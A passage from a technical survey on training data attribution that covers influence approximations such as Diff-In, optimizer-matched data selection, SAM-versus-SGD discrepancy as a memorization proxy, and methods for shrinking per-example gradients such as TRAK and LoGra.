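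The basic derivation assumes SGD, but Bae and colleagues extend it to optimizers that rescale the gradient. SOURCE can also handle training in stages. If a model trains on one dataset and then another, the first formula estimates how much of the effect of an example from the first dataset remains after the second stage.

### Adding up changes in influence

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, start from the gap between the parameters with and without example i, and estimate how much it changes at each step. Their method, Diff-In, uses

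change at step t ≈ −(tη²/n) · (H_B∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₜ) + Hᵢg_B)

where n is the number of training examples, g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian for a batch, and Hᵢ is the Hessian for example i alone. The first product reflects that, without example i, the parameters would be slightly different, and so would the batch's gradient. The second reflects that example i's own gradient changes as training on the batch moves the parameters. Diff-In multiplies each change by the test gradient and averages the results over the saved checkpoints. It computes each Hessian–vector product from the difference between two gradients.

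Diff-In can work from five evenly spaced checkpoints and the learning rates. For Adam, it also needs the saved values of v, the running average of squared gradients, which gives each parameter its own learning rate in the formula. It uses random batches instead of the original ones.

The formula leaves out the most direct effect of removing an example, which is that its gradient is missing from the updates. If the loss had no curvature, Diff-In would give every example a score of 0, although removing one would still change the parameters. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Tan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 20 epochs, once with SGD and once with Adam. They compared the estimates with leave-one-out retraining and also computed the LDS, which tests predictions for random subsets. The timings in the last column of the table come from a separate test on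 CC12M, a collection of 12 million captioned images. TRAK is a method that compares randomly projected gradients.

| Method | Leave-one-out correlation, SGD | Leave-one-out correlation, Adam | LDS, SGD | LDS, Adam | Hours for CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.354 | 0.389 | 0.042 | 0.051 | 4.14 |
| TRAK | – | – | 0.240 | 0.237 | 3.59 |
| TracIn | – | – | 0.187 | 0.172 | 15.94 |
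| SGD-influence | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.241 | 0.233 | – |
| SGD-influence, faster version | 0.629 | 0.633 | 0.214 | 0.206 | 16.05 |
| Diff-In, five checkpoints | 0.752 | 0.727 | 0.271 | 0.264 | 16.22 |
| Diff-In, last checkpoint | – | – | – | – | 3.22 |

Diff-In has the highest accuracy under both optimizers, but its lead in leave-one-out correlation is uncertain. Tan and colleagues tested each method on its own 30 highest-ranked examples, so the correlations come from different examples.

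The results also seem to contradict those of Deng and colleagues, because SGD-influence does no worse here when the model trains with Adam. But the tests differ in several ways, including that Tan and colleagues used an ordinary correlation on a few examples with very high scores, while Deng and colleagues ranked 200 random examples. Optimizer mismatch may do little harm to the scores of the most influential examples but still make the ranking of the rest unreliable, though neither study tested this.

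The timings depend mostly on the number of checkpoints. TracIn and Diff-In both used five and took about 3.2 hours per checkpoint. Diff-In's extra gradients added less than 2% to the time, probably because the test used only the last layer's parameters, so most of the time went into running images through the network. The extra gradients would take a larger share of the time if they were computed for all parameters. Elsewhere in the paper, Tan and colleagues report 59.2 minutes for Diff-In on the same 12 million pairs. They had 16 GPUs, so the table may list the total time across all of them.

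### Choosing data while the model trains

Deng and colleagues turned their error analysis into advice for *online selection*, in which an engineer scores a batch of candidates at each step and trains only on the best. A score can estimate a candidate's effect on the test loss immediately or K steps later. Looking further ahead takes in more of the candidate's effect but adds more approximation error. They give three guidelines:

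- Use a formula that matches the optimizer. When they fine-tuned the Llama model on half of the candidates, online selection with AdamW-influence gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.886, compared with 2.029 with SGD-influence.
- Prefer a short look-ahead to scores from a complete earlier run, which gave 1.957 in the same test. Scores from a complete run can still do as well or better when the learning rate is low or training is short.
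- Choose K together with the learning rate. For the fully connected MNIST network, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. The last may be too low, since 25 was the largest value they tried.

The first guideline doesn't hold for every optimizer. In *OptiSelect*, Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) derived scores for five optimizers and found that each has its own rule for ordering the data, though AdamW and one close relative share a formula. In the two-parameter example, SGD ranks A first and AdamW ranks B first. Lion uses only the sign of each entry in a mix of momentum and gradient, so A and B can tie. They tie if the momentum is strongly negative for both parameters, because then neither example changes a sign.

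Fan and colleagues tested the scores by training language models with 124 million and 720 million parameters on about half the candidates at each step. With AdamW, selection lowered the loss by 0.119 on the smaller model and 0.104 on the larger one. With Lion, it lowered the loss by 0.018 on the smaller model and raised it by 0.004 on the larger one. These results are expected if Lion's scores barely distinguish the candidates.

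Surprisingly, models trained with Muon, an optimizer that adjusts whole matrices of parameters at once, did better when AdamW's formula chose the data than when Muon's own formula did. Matching the formula to the optimizer therefore doesn't guarantee the best selection. The result doesn't show that a wrong formula can estimate influence better, because the Muon scores were approximated to save computation and Fan and colleagues ran each setting only once. Selection saved no computation for any of the five optimizers, since scoring the candidates meant processing twice as much text, and ordinary training on that much text gave a lower loss.

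## Scoring examples by the discrepancy between two optimizers

Networks trained on the same data with different optimizers can learn different things. Optimizer discrepancy scores each training example by comparing how a network trained with SGD and one trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) handle it. The score is useful only if SAM treats memorized examples differently from the rest.

### How SAM takes a step

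SGD lowers the loss at the current parameters. SAM looks for parameters where the loss is low and also stays low nearby, so it tries to minimize the highest loss within a distance ρ of θ. Finding that highest point exactly would take too long, so each step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss L at the current parameters θ.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill along this gradient.
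3. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at the shifted point.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary step using the gradient from the shifted point.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Influence of Overparameterization on Sharpness-aware Minimization*, write the update as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ∇L(θₜ + ρ · ∇L(θₜ)/‖∇L(θₜ)‖)

Two one-parameter losses illustrate what SAM responds to. Both have the form ½ × curvature × (distance from the minimum)², and ρ is 0.1.

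| | Flat valley | Sharp valley |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 1 | 9 |
| Distance from the minimum | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Loss | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Loss after a shift of 0.1 outward | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Gradient that SGD uses | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Gradient that SAM uses | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The losses start out equal, but the same shift raises the loss much more in the sharp valley. The shift also prevents SAM from settling in the sharp valley. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent reaches the bottom of either valley. SAM ends up jumping from one side of the minimum to the other. In the flat valley it stays about 0.005 from the minimum, with a remaining loss of about 0.00001. In the sharp valley the distance is about 0.08 and the remaining loss about 0.03. A large network can move in many directions, so it can usually leave a sharp valley for a flatter one.

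These two losses only illustrate sharpness. The discrepancy score compares trained networks and doesn't involve measuring curvature.

### A proxy for memorization

Agiollo, Kim and Khanna (2024) wanted to use memorization scores to choose training data, but Feldman and Zhang's procedure requires training too many models. *Approximating Memorization Using Loss Surface Geometry for Dataset Pruning and Summarization* instead proposes using the discrepancy between SAM and SGD to find atypical examples. In their analysis, the loss landscape is flatter for typical examples than for atypical ones. A plausible reason is that hundreds of orange tigers support the same prediction, so a small shift in the parameters barely affects any of them, while the fit to a lone white tiger can depend on a few finely tuned parameters.

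The discrepancy correlated better with memorization scores than the other quick proxies that Agiollo and colleagues tested. It also outperformed existing methods at pruning a dataset and at summarizing it, which means choosing a small subset to stand in for the whole. The correlation is more direct evidence than the pruning and summarization results that the discrepancy measures memorization.

The advantage held both in standard training, where atypical examples help, and in few-shot learning, where a model gets only a few examples per class and atypical ones can hurt. If a model learns "tiger" from five photographs and one shows a white tiger, a fifth of its examples show a rare case. An engineer using the ranking therefore has to decide whether to keep the typical or the atypical examples.

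### When to compare the networks

Optimizer discrepancy uses networks trained with SGD and SAM on the full dataset, whereas the memorization score requires networks trained without the example. The discrepancy detects memorized examples only indirectly, through SAM's effect on how the network fits them, and this effect changes during training.

Comparing the predicted labels at the end of training would be nearly useless. In *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026), networks trained with SAM averaged at least 99.992% accuracy on their training data over the last 50 of 250 epochs, or at most about four errors on 50,000 images. If the SGD network fits the data equally well, nearly every image gets a score of zero. Probabilities and losses can still differ, but the differences may be small. Xu, Wang and colleagues warn in *UNSEEN* that scores from networks that fit their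 training data almost perfectly are a weak basis for pruning.

The optimizers differ more visibly in the middle of training, at least on wrong labels. Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2024), in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 25% of the labels wrong. Under both optimizers, the network learned the correctly labelled images first and began to fit the wrong labels after about 100 epochs, but it fit them much more slowly with SAM. However, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late In Training*, found that SAM selects flatter minima in the late phase. Scores from the middle and the end of training may therefore highlight different examples.

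SAM may also simply learn more slowly. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues observe in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* that networks tend to learn highly memorized examples late. Any slower optimizer would then lag furthest behind on those examples, and the discrepancy would track memorization even if flatness played no role. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) considers a similar explanation for why language models pretrained with SAM forget less of their earlier training during fine-tuning. SAM still had the advantage over AdamW when the models had the same pretraining loss, so slow learning can't fully explain that benefit.

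Optimizer discrepancy needs the same check, which an engineer can do by comparing the two networks at equal training loss instead of at the same epoch. If the discrepancy then no longer correlates with memorization, SAM adds no information beyond a record of when one network learned each example, which takes only one training run to collect.

### Large networks and chance differences

The score also requires a network large enough for the two optimizers to find different solutions. Shin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 units. SGD and SAM found similar solutions with 5 or 10 units, but with 100 or 1,000, SAM's solutions were simpler and varied less between random seeds. SAM's lead in accuracy tended to grow with network size on images, text, molecules and a video game. On a small network, most of the measured discrepancy could therefore be due to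 chance.

The scores also depend on the distance ρ. At ρ = 0, SAM is the same as SGD and the discrepancy is only noise. A fixed ρ spreads over more parameters in a larger network, so each parameter moves less, and Shin and colleagues found that the best ρ tended to rise with network size. A ρ chosen for a small network may therefore give weak scores on a large one.

Even in a large network, the discrepancy between one SGD run and one SAM run reflects random variation as well as the effect of SAM. Giving both runs the same starting parameters and batch order removes some of this variation, and averaging over several pairs removes more. A second SGD network with a different seed is a useful control, because two SGD networks will also tend to disagree about unusual images. If the discrepancy between SGD and SAM doesn't rank examples better than the discrepancy between the two SGD networks, the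 gain comes from having two networks, and there is no reason to spend the extra computation on SAM.

SAM does more than add noise to training. *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* replaced SAM's uphill shift with a shift in a random direction, and validation accuracy fell substantially, although the networks still fitted their training data well.

### Where SAM improves accuracy

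Kim and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the proxy paper, studied which test images SAM classifies correctly more often than SGD does. For each test image, they took the influences of all training images in its class and divided them by their sum, so that the shares p add up to 1. They computed the entropy of these shares, −Σ p·log p, which is high if many training images contribute equally and low if a few dominate. For four training images, the entropy is 1.39 if each share is 0.25, and 0.17 if the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

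They sorted the test images into five groups by entropy. The lowest group contained unusual images, such as a white tiger and a bicycle with people beside it, and the highest contained ordinary tigers and bicycles. SAM was clearly more accurate than SGD on the lowest group, while SGD had a negligible lead on the highest. SAM's gains therefore came mostly from test images that depend on a few memorized training images, the kind of difference the proxy relies on.

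But each unusual test image that Kim and colleagues show has a near-duplicate in the training set, so some of SAM's gain may come from matching near-duplicates rather than learning what white tigers have in common. Repeating the comparison after removing the near-duplicates would separate these explanations.

The influence scores support the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues kept the pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.2 and looked at the strongest ones at each level of memorization. With SGD, strong influence was concentrated among the most memorized training images. With SAM, images with memorization scores between about 0.6 and 0.85 also contributed a lot.

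### Does SAM raise memorization scores?

Kim and colleagues also report that SAM gives higher memorization scores than SGD overall. Fewer CIFAR-100 images scored near zero, and the increase was spread over the rest of the range rather than concentrated at the top, where they expect pure noise. They conclude that SAM memorizes rare but useful patterns.

This result is hard to reconcile with SAM's better test accuracy. The average memorization score over all training images is the networks' accuracy on images they trained on minus their accuracy on images left out. If both optimizers fit the training data almost perfectly, the one with higher accuracy on unseen images must have the lower average score. In a separate experiment by Kim and colleagues, networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-100 reached 67.7% test accuracy with SGD and 69.1% with SAM. With a perfect fit, the average scores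 would be about 0.32 for SGD and 0.31 for SAM.

The most likely explanation is a difference in how the networks were trained. Kim and colleagues trained their own networks with SAM but took the SGD scores from Feldman and Zhang's published results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the optimizer's effect. SAM may still raise the scores of some images and lower those of others, but showing that SAM memorizes more on average would require SGD networks trained in the same setup.

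Their privacy experiments don't depend on the published scores. A *membership inference attack* uses a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training set. Kim and colleagues trained networks on 256 random halves of each dataset and attacked them. The last two columns show the share of training examples that the LiRA attack identified when limited to wrongly flagging 0.1% of the examples outside the training set.

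| Dataset | Test accuracy, SGD | Test accuracy, SAM | Identified, SGD | Identified, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 69.1% | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 93.1% | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 76.5% | 77.4% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Texas-100 (medical records) | 46.9% | 49.2% | 6.9% | 8.2% |

SAM networks are more accurate than SGD networks and easier to attack. This can happen without higher memorization scores, because LiRA uses the network's confidence, while the memorization score counts only whether the predicted label is correct. Kim and colleagues found that SGD networks make extremely confident predictions on more unseen examples than SAM networks do, which makes those examples look like training examples. The real training examples are therefore easier to distinguish in SAM networks.

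Kim and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model that has more weights than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Suppose there are two independent features with mean 0 and variances of 4 and 1, and one training example, x = (2, 1), with a target of 1. The smallest weights that fit it, (0.4, 0.2), represent SGD. To represent SAM, they add a penalty on weights for features that vary a lot. With a penalty strength of 1, the solution is about (0.31, 0.38). Both solutions fit the example exactly, but the variance of the output on new examples falls from 0.68 to 0.53. The model now relies less on the dominant feature and more on the weaker one, like a network that relies less on orange fur and more on the animal's shape. The theorem covers only linear models and a small enough penalty, but it shows how an optimizer could improve the use of rare features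 and also expose training examples.

### The case that SAM memorizes less

Several theoretical papers conclude that SAM limits memorization. *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) models each image as a set of patches, one carrying a signal that matches the label and the others containing random noise. A network can fit the training set by learning the signal or by memorizing each image's noise. The network's units are active only when their input is positive, and an inactive unit has a gradient of zero.

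When a unit responds to the noise in an image from the current batch, SAM's uphill shift turns the unit off. The gradient at the shifted point is then zero for that unit and that noise, so the step doesn't strengthen the response. SGD doesn't make this shift, and it learns noise and signal at comparable rates. SGD generalizes well only if the signal gets stronger as the images get larger, while SAM needs almost no such increase.

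Chen and colleagues prove this for a two-layer network trained first with SAM and then with SGD. By the end of training, the network fits essentially all its training labels, including wrong ones. Their result therefore describes what the network learns first, and doesn't imply that the finished network has low memorization scores.

Luong and colleagues describe a different mechanism, which involves wrong labels. Suppose two images of the same class share a feature, but one has the wrong label. Midway through training, a linear classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.73 for both. The correctly labelled image pulls the feature's weight towards the true class with a strength of 0.27, and the mislabelled one pulls it the other way with a strength of 0.73, so the net pull towards the wrong label is 0.46. SAM's shift makes the fit to each image worse, which strengthens both pulls, but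 the correctly labelled image's pull grows more. With a suitable ρ, the pulls grow to 0.50 and 0.88, and the net pull towards the wrong label falls to 0.38.

To test this in deep networks, Luong and colleagues gave half of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels. At any point in training, SAM reduced between 35% and 45% of the gradient's entries compared with SGD, and these entries increasingly matched the gradient of the mislabelled images. When they restored only those entries to their SGD values, the network fitted nearly 80% of the wrong labels by the end of training, compared with about 30% under ordinary SAM. Accuracy on the correctly labelled images hardly changed. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the intervention changed only the entries that matter according to the theory.

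*A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) also finds that SAM favours simpler solutions, in which the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. Rajiv Khanna co-wrote it and also worked on the proxy and the privacy study, so the disagreement isn't between rival groups. It comes partly from different definitions of memorization. The stability analysis counts an example as memorized if it activates a hidden unit of its own, while Kim and colleagues use Feldman's score, which depends on what happens when the example is left out of training.

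Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* that SAM makes a network learn its features more evenly, an effect separate from flatness. This account is closer to that of Kim and colleagues. If it is right, the proxy could work well even if its original explanation, the shape of the loss surface, is incomplete.

### Rare examples and wrong labels

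SAM could help a network learn rare examples and still slow its learning of wrong labels. The proxy can tell a white tiger from a cat labelled "chair" only if this difference is large enough.

The mechanism that Luong and colleagues describe suggests that the discrepancy could help separate mislabelled examples from rare ones. The mislabelled cat shares nearly all its features with correctly labelled cats, whose gradients oppose its own. The white tiger shares its stripes and shape with orange tigers, whose gradients reinforce its own. But it shares its colour with white rabbits, which have a different label, so SAM may also slow the learning of the colour that makes it rare. The separation is therefore likely to be partial, and weakest for images that resemble little else in their class.

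Suppose that halfway through training, SAM has a higher loss than SGD on a mislabelled cat and a lower loss on a white tiger. The sign of the difference would separate the two examples, but a score that uses only its size would rank them together. An engineer can check for this by deliberately changing some labels, training a network with each optimizer, and comparing where the changed examples rank with and without the sign.

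The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes separating atypical examples from noise as a gap in the field. It warns that researchers who confuse the two may filter out valid rare examples or put extra effort into teaching the model wrong labels. One test it describes is to train several networks and check whether they agree about an example, since they should disagree less about valid rare examples than about outliers. This requires more than one SGD network and one SAM network, so it loses some of the computation the proxy saves. Otherwise, someone has to look at the top-ranked images, as with TracIn's self-influence.

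### What the two trainings cost

SAM computes two gradients per step, so a SAM training takes about as much computation as two SGD trainings of the same length. Training both networks therefore costs about three SGD trainings, or two extra if the SGD network already exists. Scoring the examples afterwards takes one pass through each network. At the four GPU-hours that Feldman and Zhang needed for each CIFAR-100 network, the comparison with retraining looks like this:

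| Procedure | Equivalent SGD trainings | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy, SGD network available | 2 | 8 |
| Discrepancy from scratch | 3 | 12 |
| Discrepancy averaged over five pairs | 15 | 60 |
| Random subsets, error of about 0.1 | 120 | 480 |
| Feldman and Zhang's full set | 4,000 | 16,000 |

SAM also needs little extra memory. *SAMPa* (2024), which describes a version of SAM for two GPUs, reports that ordinary SAM needs memory for two copies of the parameters, one gradient and one batch. The score is one four-byte number per example, so the scores for 50,000 images take up 200 kilobytes. Storing the gradient of each image for a ResNet50, which has about 24 million parameters, would take nearly 5 terabytes.

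Gradient methods don't always need that storage, however, because TracIn's self-influence uses only the length of each gradient. Computing it at ten checkpoints takes about ten epochs' worth of gradients, while training with SAM for 100 epochs takes 200 epochs' worth. Computing gradients one example at a time is slower than computing batch averages, but if checkpoints are already saved, TracIn will often still take less time. Optimizer discrepancy makes more sense if there are no checkpoints, or if the available software can't compute a separate gradient for each example.

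For language models, the extra training is a bigger obstacle. The method would compare AdamW, their usual optimizer, with a version of SAM built on it. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* used SAM to pretrain models with 20 to 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens, so SAM pretraining is feasible at a small scale. For a model with tens of billions of parameters, a SAM run would take about twice the computation of the original pretraining and produce only one score per text.

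Zhou and colleagues' finding about late training suggests a version that needs less compute. An engineer could take a late SGD checkpoint, continue from it once with SGD and once with SAM, and compare the results. If each continuation lasts a tenth as long as the original SGD run, the two together take about 30% of that run's compute. This version would need to be tested separately against memorization scores, because it skips the middle of training, where SAM slows the fitting of wrong labels.

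Neither version identifies the test predictions that an example affected. Computing the discrepancy on a test image shows only that the two networks' outputs differ for that image, not which training images caused the difference.

The score can at most shorten the search for strong links from memorized training images, by letting an engineer compute cross-influence only for the high-scoring images. On CIFAR-100 the reduction is limited, because over a third of the training images had memorization scores above 0.25 in Feldman and Zhang's experiment. The engineer should compute the cross-influences on the SGD network, because the standard influence function assumes that training minimized the average loss, which SAM doesn't do. *Attributing Data for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) deals with the SAM case separately.

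## Reducing the cost of parameter gradients

Influence functions and TracIn need the parameter gradient of every training example, and computing and storing these gradients takes most of the compute and storage they use. Some methods reduce this by shortening the gradients, some by computing the dot products without building the gradients, and some by computing gradients for only a small part of the training set.

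### What one gradient per example costs

When a GPU trains a layer, it multiplies a matrix of the batch's output slopes by a matrix of the batch's inputs. This adds up the examples' gradients, so the result is as large as the layer's parameters whatever the batch size. Keeping the gradients separate requires a result of that size for each example. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2024) calculates that one example's gradient takes 32 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters, at four bytes each. A GPU with 80 GB of memory could hold two of these gradients, but then the model wouldn't fit. Engineers often have to process one example at a time, which wastes much of the GPU's speed.

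TracInCP with C checkpoints needs every training example's gradient at each checkpoint. That takes about as much computation as C more epochs of training, plus C gradients for each query (the test example or model answer to explain). In a *dattri-LLM* test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, four H200 GPUs scored 299 sequences per second, each 512 tokens long. At that speed, a million sequences take 56 minutes per checkpoint, or 4.6 hours for five checkpoints. That is practical for a fine-tuning set, but Choe and colleagues estimate that one pass over the pretraining data of a large language model often costs more than $1 million.

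Storing the gradients avoids computing them again for the next query, but at full length they take up far too much space:

1 million examples × 1 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 2 petabytes per checkpoint

Storing a million full gradients would cost about $44,000 a month at the cloud storage price that Choe and colleagues quote, $0.03 per terabyte-hour. If each gradient is shortened to 8,192 numbers, all million take up about 16 GB and fit on a laptop.

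### Leaving parameters out

The simplest way to shorten a gradient is to ignore some of the layers. Storage falls in proportion, but computing time may not, because the backward pass still has to reach the earliest remaining layer. Keeping only the last layer, as Garima and colleagues often did, reduces both storage and computing time. Choe and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a subset of layers doesn't capture an example's overall influence.

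For fine-tuned models, *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) offers a better choice of parameters. It freezes the original model and trains two thin matrices for each chosen layer, whose product is added to the layer's weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, two matrices of rank 8 have 65,536 parameters in total, compared with 16.8 million in the layer, so the gradient is 256 times shorter. If the developers fine-tuned the model with LoRA, this gradient also covers every parameter that the fine-tuning data could change. LoRA gradients are a poor guide to the effects of the pretraining data, because those effects lie in the frozen weights.

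### Why random projection works, and when it fails

Random projection keeps some information about every parameter. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (2, −1) have a dot product of 5. Random projection can reduce each gradient to a single number by multiplying its entries by random signs and adding them up, using the same signs for both gradients. With the signs (+, +), the gradients become 4 and 1, and their product is 4. With (+, −), they become 2 and 3, and their product is 6. The other two choices of signs also give 4 and 6, so the average is 5, which equals the original dot product.

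The matching entries contribute 3 × 2 and 1 × (−1) every time, because each random sign meets itself and cancels. The mismatched entries contribute 3 × (−1) and 1 × 2 with a sign that is positive half of the time, so they average out. Repeating this d times with new signs and averaging the products reduces the random error. For two gradients that are nearly perpendicular, the standard deviation of the error is about

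length of the first gradient × length of the second gradient / √d

The formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a few thousand numbers can replace a billion. The *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma* gives a related guarantee for a whole dataset. With high probability, the projection preserves all distances between n gradients to within a fraction ε if d is on the order of log(n)/ε² (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025, *GraSS*).

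The error can still be too large to find a few influential examples among many. With d = 8,192, the cosine between two gradients has an error of about 0.011. Suppose one training text has a true cosine of 0.03 with the query and a million others have a cosine of 0. The error will give more than 3,000 of the others an estimated cosine above 0.03. Projection is therefore nearly useless for finding weak matches, though it is reliable for strong ones. Without normalization, the problem is worse for long gradients because the error grows with their length.

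Influence functions also multiply by an inverse Hessian, and a projection that preserves distances doesn't necessarily preserve the result. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) shows that, when both gradients lie in the range of the curvature matrix and there is no damping, the projection preserves influence exactly only if it maps no two points in that range to the same place. This requires d to be at least the matrix's rank, which can be as high as n if the matrix is built from n training gradients.

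With damping λ, the required size depends instead on the *effective dimension*, the sum of c/(c + λ) over all directions, where c is the curvature in each direction. For example, ten directions with curvature 100 and a thousand with curvature 0.01 have an effective dimension of about 20 when λ = 1, because damping reduces the contribution of each flat direction to about 0.01. Heavy damping makes compression safer but moves the estimate further from the effect of retraining.

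### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, combine projection with an approximation that turns the network into a much simpler model:

1. Near the trained parameters, treat the log-odds of the correct class as a linear function of the parameters. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients.
2. Project each gradient to a short vector φ.
3. Score each training example i for a test example j with a standard formula for logistic regression, φⱼᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ). Here Φ contains the projected gradients of all training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of i.
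4. Repeat with several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set the smallest ones to exactly zero, since most training examples have no real effect on a given prediction.

The matrix ΦᵀΦ, which has only d × d entries, takes the place of the Hessian. The factor 1 − pᵢ gives little weight to examples that the network already fits well. Without steps 4 and 5, TRAK is essentially an influence function with projected gradients and the Gauss–Newton approximation.

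Park and colleagues compared TRAK with *datamodels*, which fit a linear formula to the results of thousands of retrained networks. On image and text classifiers, TRAK reached a similar linear datamodeling score (LDS) with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. But the averaging in step 4 requires several trained networks, so the full method is unsuitable for a model that its developers can afford to train only once. Park and colleagues suggest using several checkpoints from one run instead.

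Projecting a gradient can also take more computation than calculating it. For a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 numbers per projected gradient, Choe and colleagues estimate that an ordinary projection matrix would take up 128 TB. Park and colleagues wrote an optimized routine for this step, but TRAK still ran out of memory when Choe and colleagues tried it on models with over a billion parameters.

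### Projecting each layer before its gradient exists

Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, avoids both the huge projection matrix and the full gradient. For each token, a layer's gradient is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. LoGra projects each vector to a smaller size, for example from 4,096 numbers to 64, before multiplying them. Summing the products over all tokens gives a 64-by-64 matrix, which is the same result as computing the full gradient and projecting it with a suitably structured matrix. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this shrinks the projection matrices from 128 TB to about 1 GB.

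Garima and colleagues had already projected errors and features separately, but LoGra does this throughout a large model and adds a projected Hessian. On three small benchmarks, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC. It was clearly more accurate than the plain product of gradients, a comparison of internal representations, and TRAK, which was not included in the language benchmark. Choe and colleagues attribute part of the advantage over TRAK to LoGra's ability to keep more numbers per gradient.

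Later work speeds up the compression. Hu and colleagues note that a single example's gradient contains many zeros, because many of the network's units are inactive for any one input. A batch sum has fewer, since different examples activate different units. Their method keeps only some of the gradient's entries, then adds each one, with a random sign, to a single position in the short vector. This takes one addition per nonzero entry, however long the short vector is. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a version for linear layers compressed gradients up to 165% faster than LoGra. The time for a whole pass falls by less, since the model still has to process every text. *FlashSketch* (2026) makes the projection step up to 3.2 times faster again with a better GPU routine, but this was tested only on the small MNIST digit dataset.

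### Dot products without gradients

TracIn needs only the dot products of gradients, and there is an exact way to get them from the layer's inputs a and output slopes g. For two texts, with positions t in the first and s in the second, one layer contributes

sum over all t and s of (aₜ · aₛ) × (gₜ · gₛ)

This extends the formula for a classifier's last layer, where each image has only one position. It is exact, and training already computes both sets of vectors.

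Storing the vectors instead of the full gradient saves space only when the text is short enough. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the vectors for a 512-token text contain 4.2 million numbers, a quarter as many as the full gradient. At 2,048 tokens, the two are the same size. Computing time also depends on how many comparisons use each gradient. Comparing eight 512-token texts with one query of the same length takes about 17 billion multiplications with the vectors and 77 billion with full gradients. With 16 queries, the vectors take 275 billion and full gradients take 208 billion, because comparing full gradients takes few multiplications once they are built.

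For each layer, the library in *dattri-LLM* estimates the resources needed to build full gradients and to use the vectors, then picks the method that needs less. In a test on a model with 410 million parameters, always building full gradients took 16–50% longer for texts of 32 to 512 tokens and needed 4.8 times as much GPU memory for the shortest texts. Always using the vectors took about 17% longer at 2,048 tokens.

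Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, use the same identity during training. They compute the dot products between the gradients of all examples in a batch to find examples whose gradients are unlike the rest, which they treat as a sign that the model may reveal those examples. On GPT-2, this raised the time per step from 0.53 to 0.59 seconds. However, the method compares only examples from the same batch, so using it to get cross-influence would also require running the test example through the network at every step.

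The table below compares the options for the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a text of 512 tokens. Its last row adds a compression from *LoRIF*, which replaces each small matrix with the product of a column vector and a row vector.

| What to store | Numbers per text | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 16.8 million | Nothing |
| Inputs and output slopes | 4.2 million | Nothing |
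| Gradient of a rank-8 LoRA adapter | 65,536 | Effects on the frozen weights |
| LoGra, 64 × 64 | 4,096 | Weak matches, through random error |
| LoGra with one column and one row | 128 | Also whatever one column and one row can't represent |

### Skipping most of the gradients

All of these methods still run every training example through the model. Preselection avoids this by using a text search to pick candidates and computing gradients only for those. A common search method is *TF-IDF*, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. If the search keeps 10,000 of a million texts, computing the gradients takes 1% of the computation needed for the full set. The search has to be repeated for each new query, though.

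Choe and colleagues warn that a word search can miss texts that are related in meaning to the query but share few words with it. This matters most for large models. For example, a word search could easily have missed the spaceship story that Grosse and colleagues found.

Another approach is to train a small network to predict the influence scores. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) computes LoRA gradients for a sample of training texts and queries and records the cosine between the gradients for each text-query pair. It then trains an encoder, which turns a text into a short vector, so that the cosines between its vectors match the recorded ones. The training loss rewards agreement across the whole batch and puts extra weight on the most influential texts for each query. After training, scoring a new text takes one pass through the encoder and requires no gradients.

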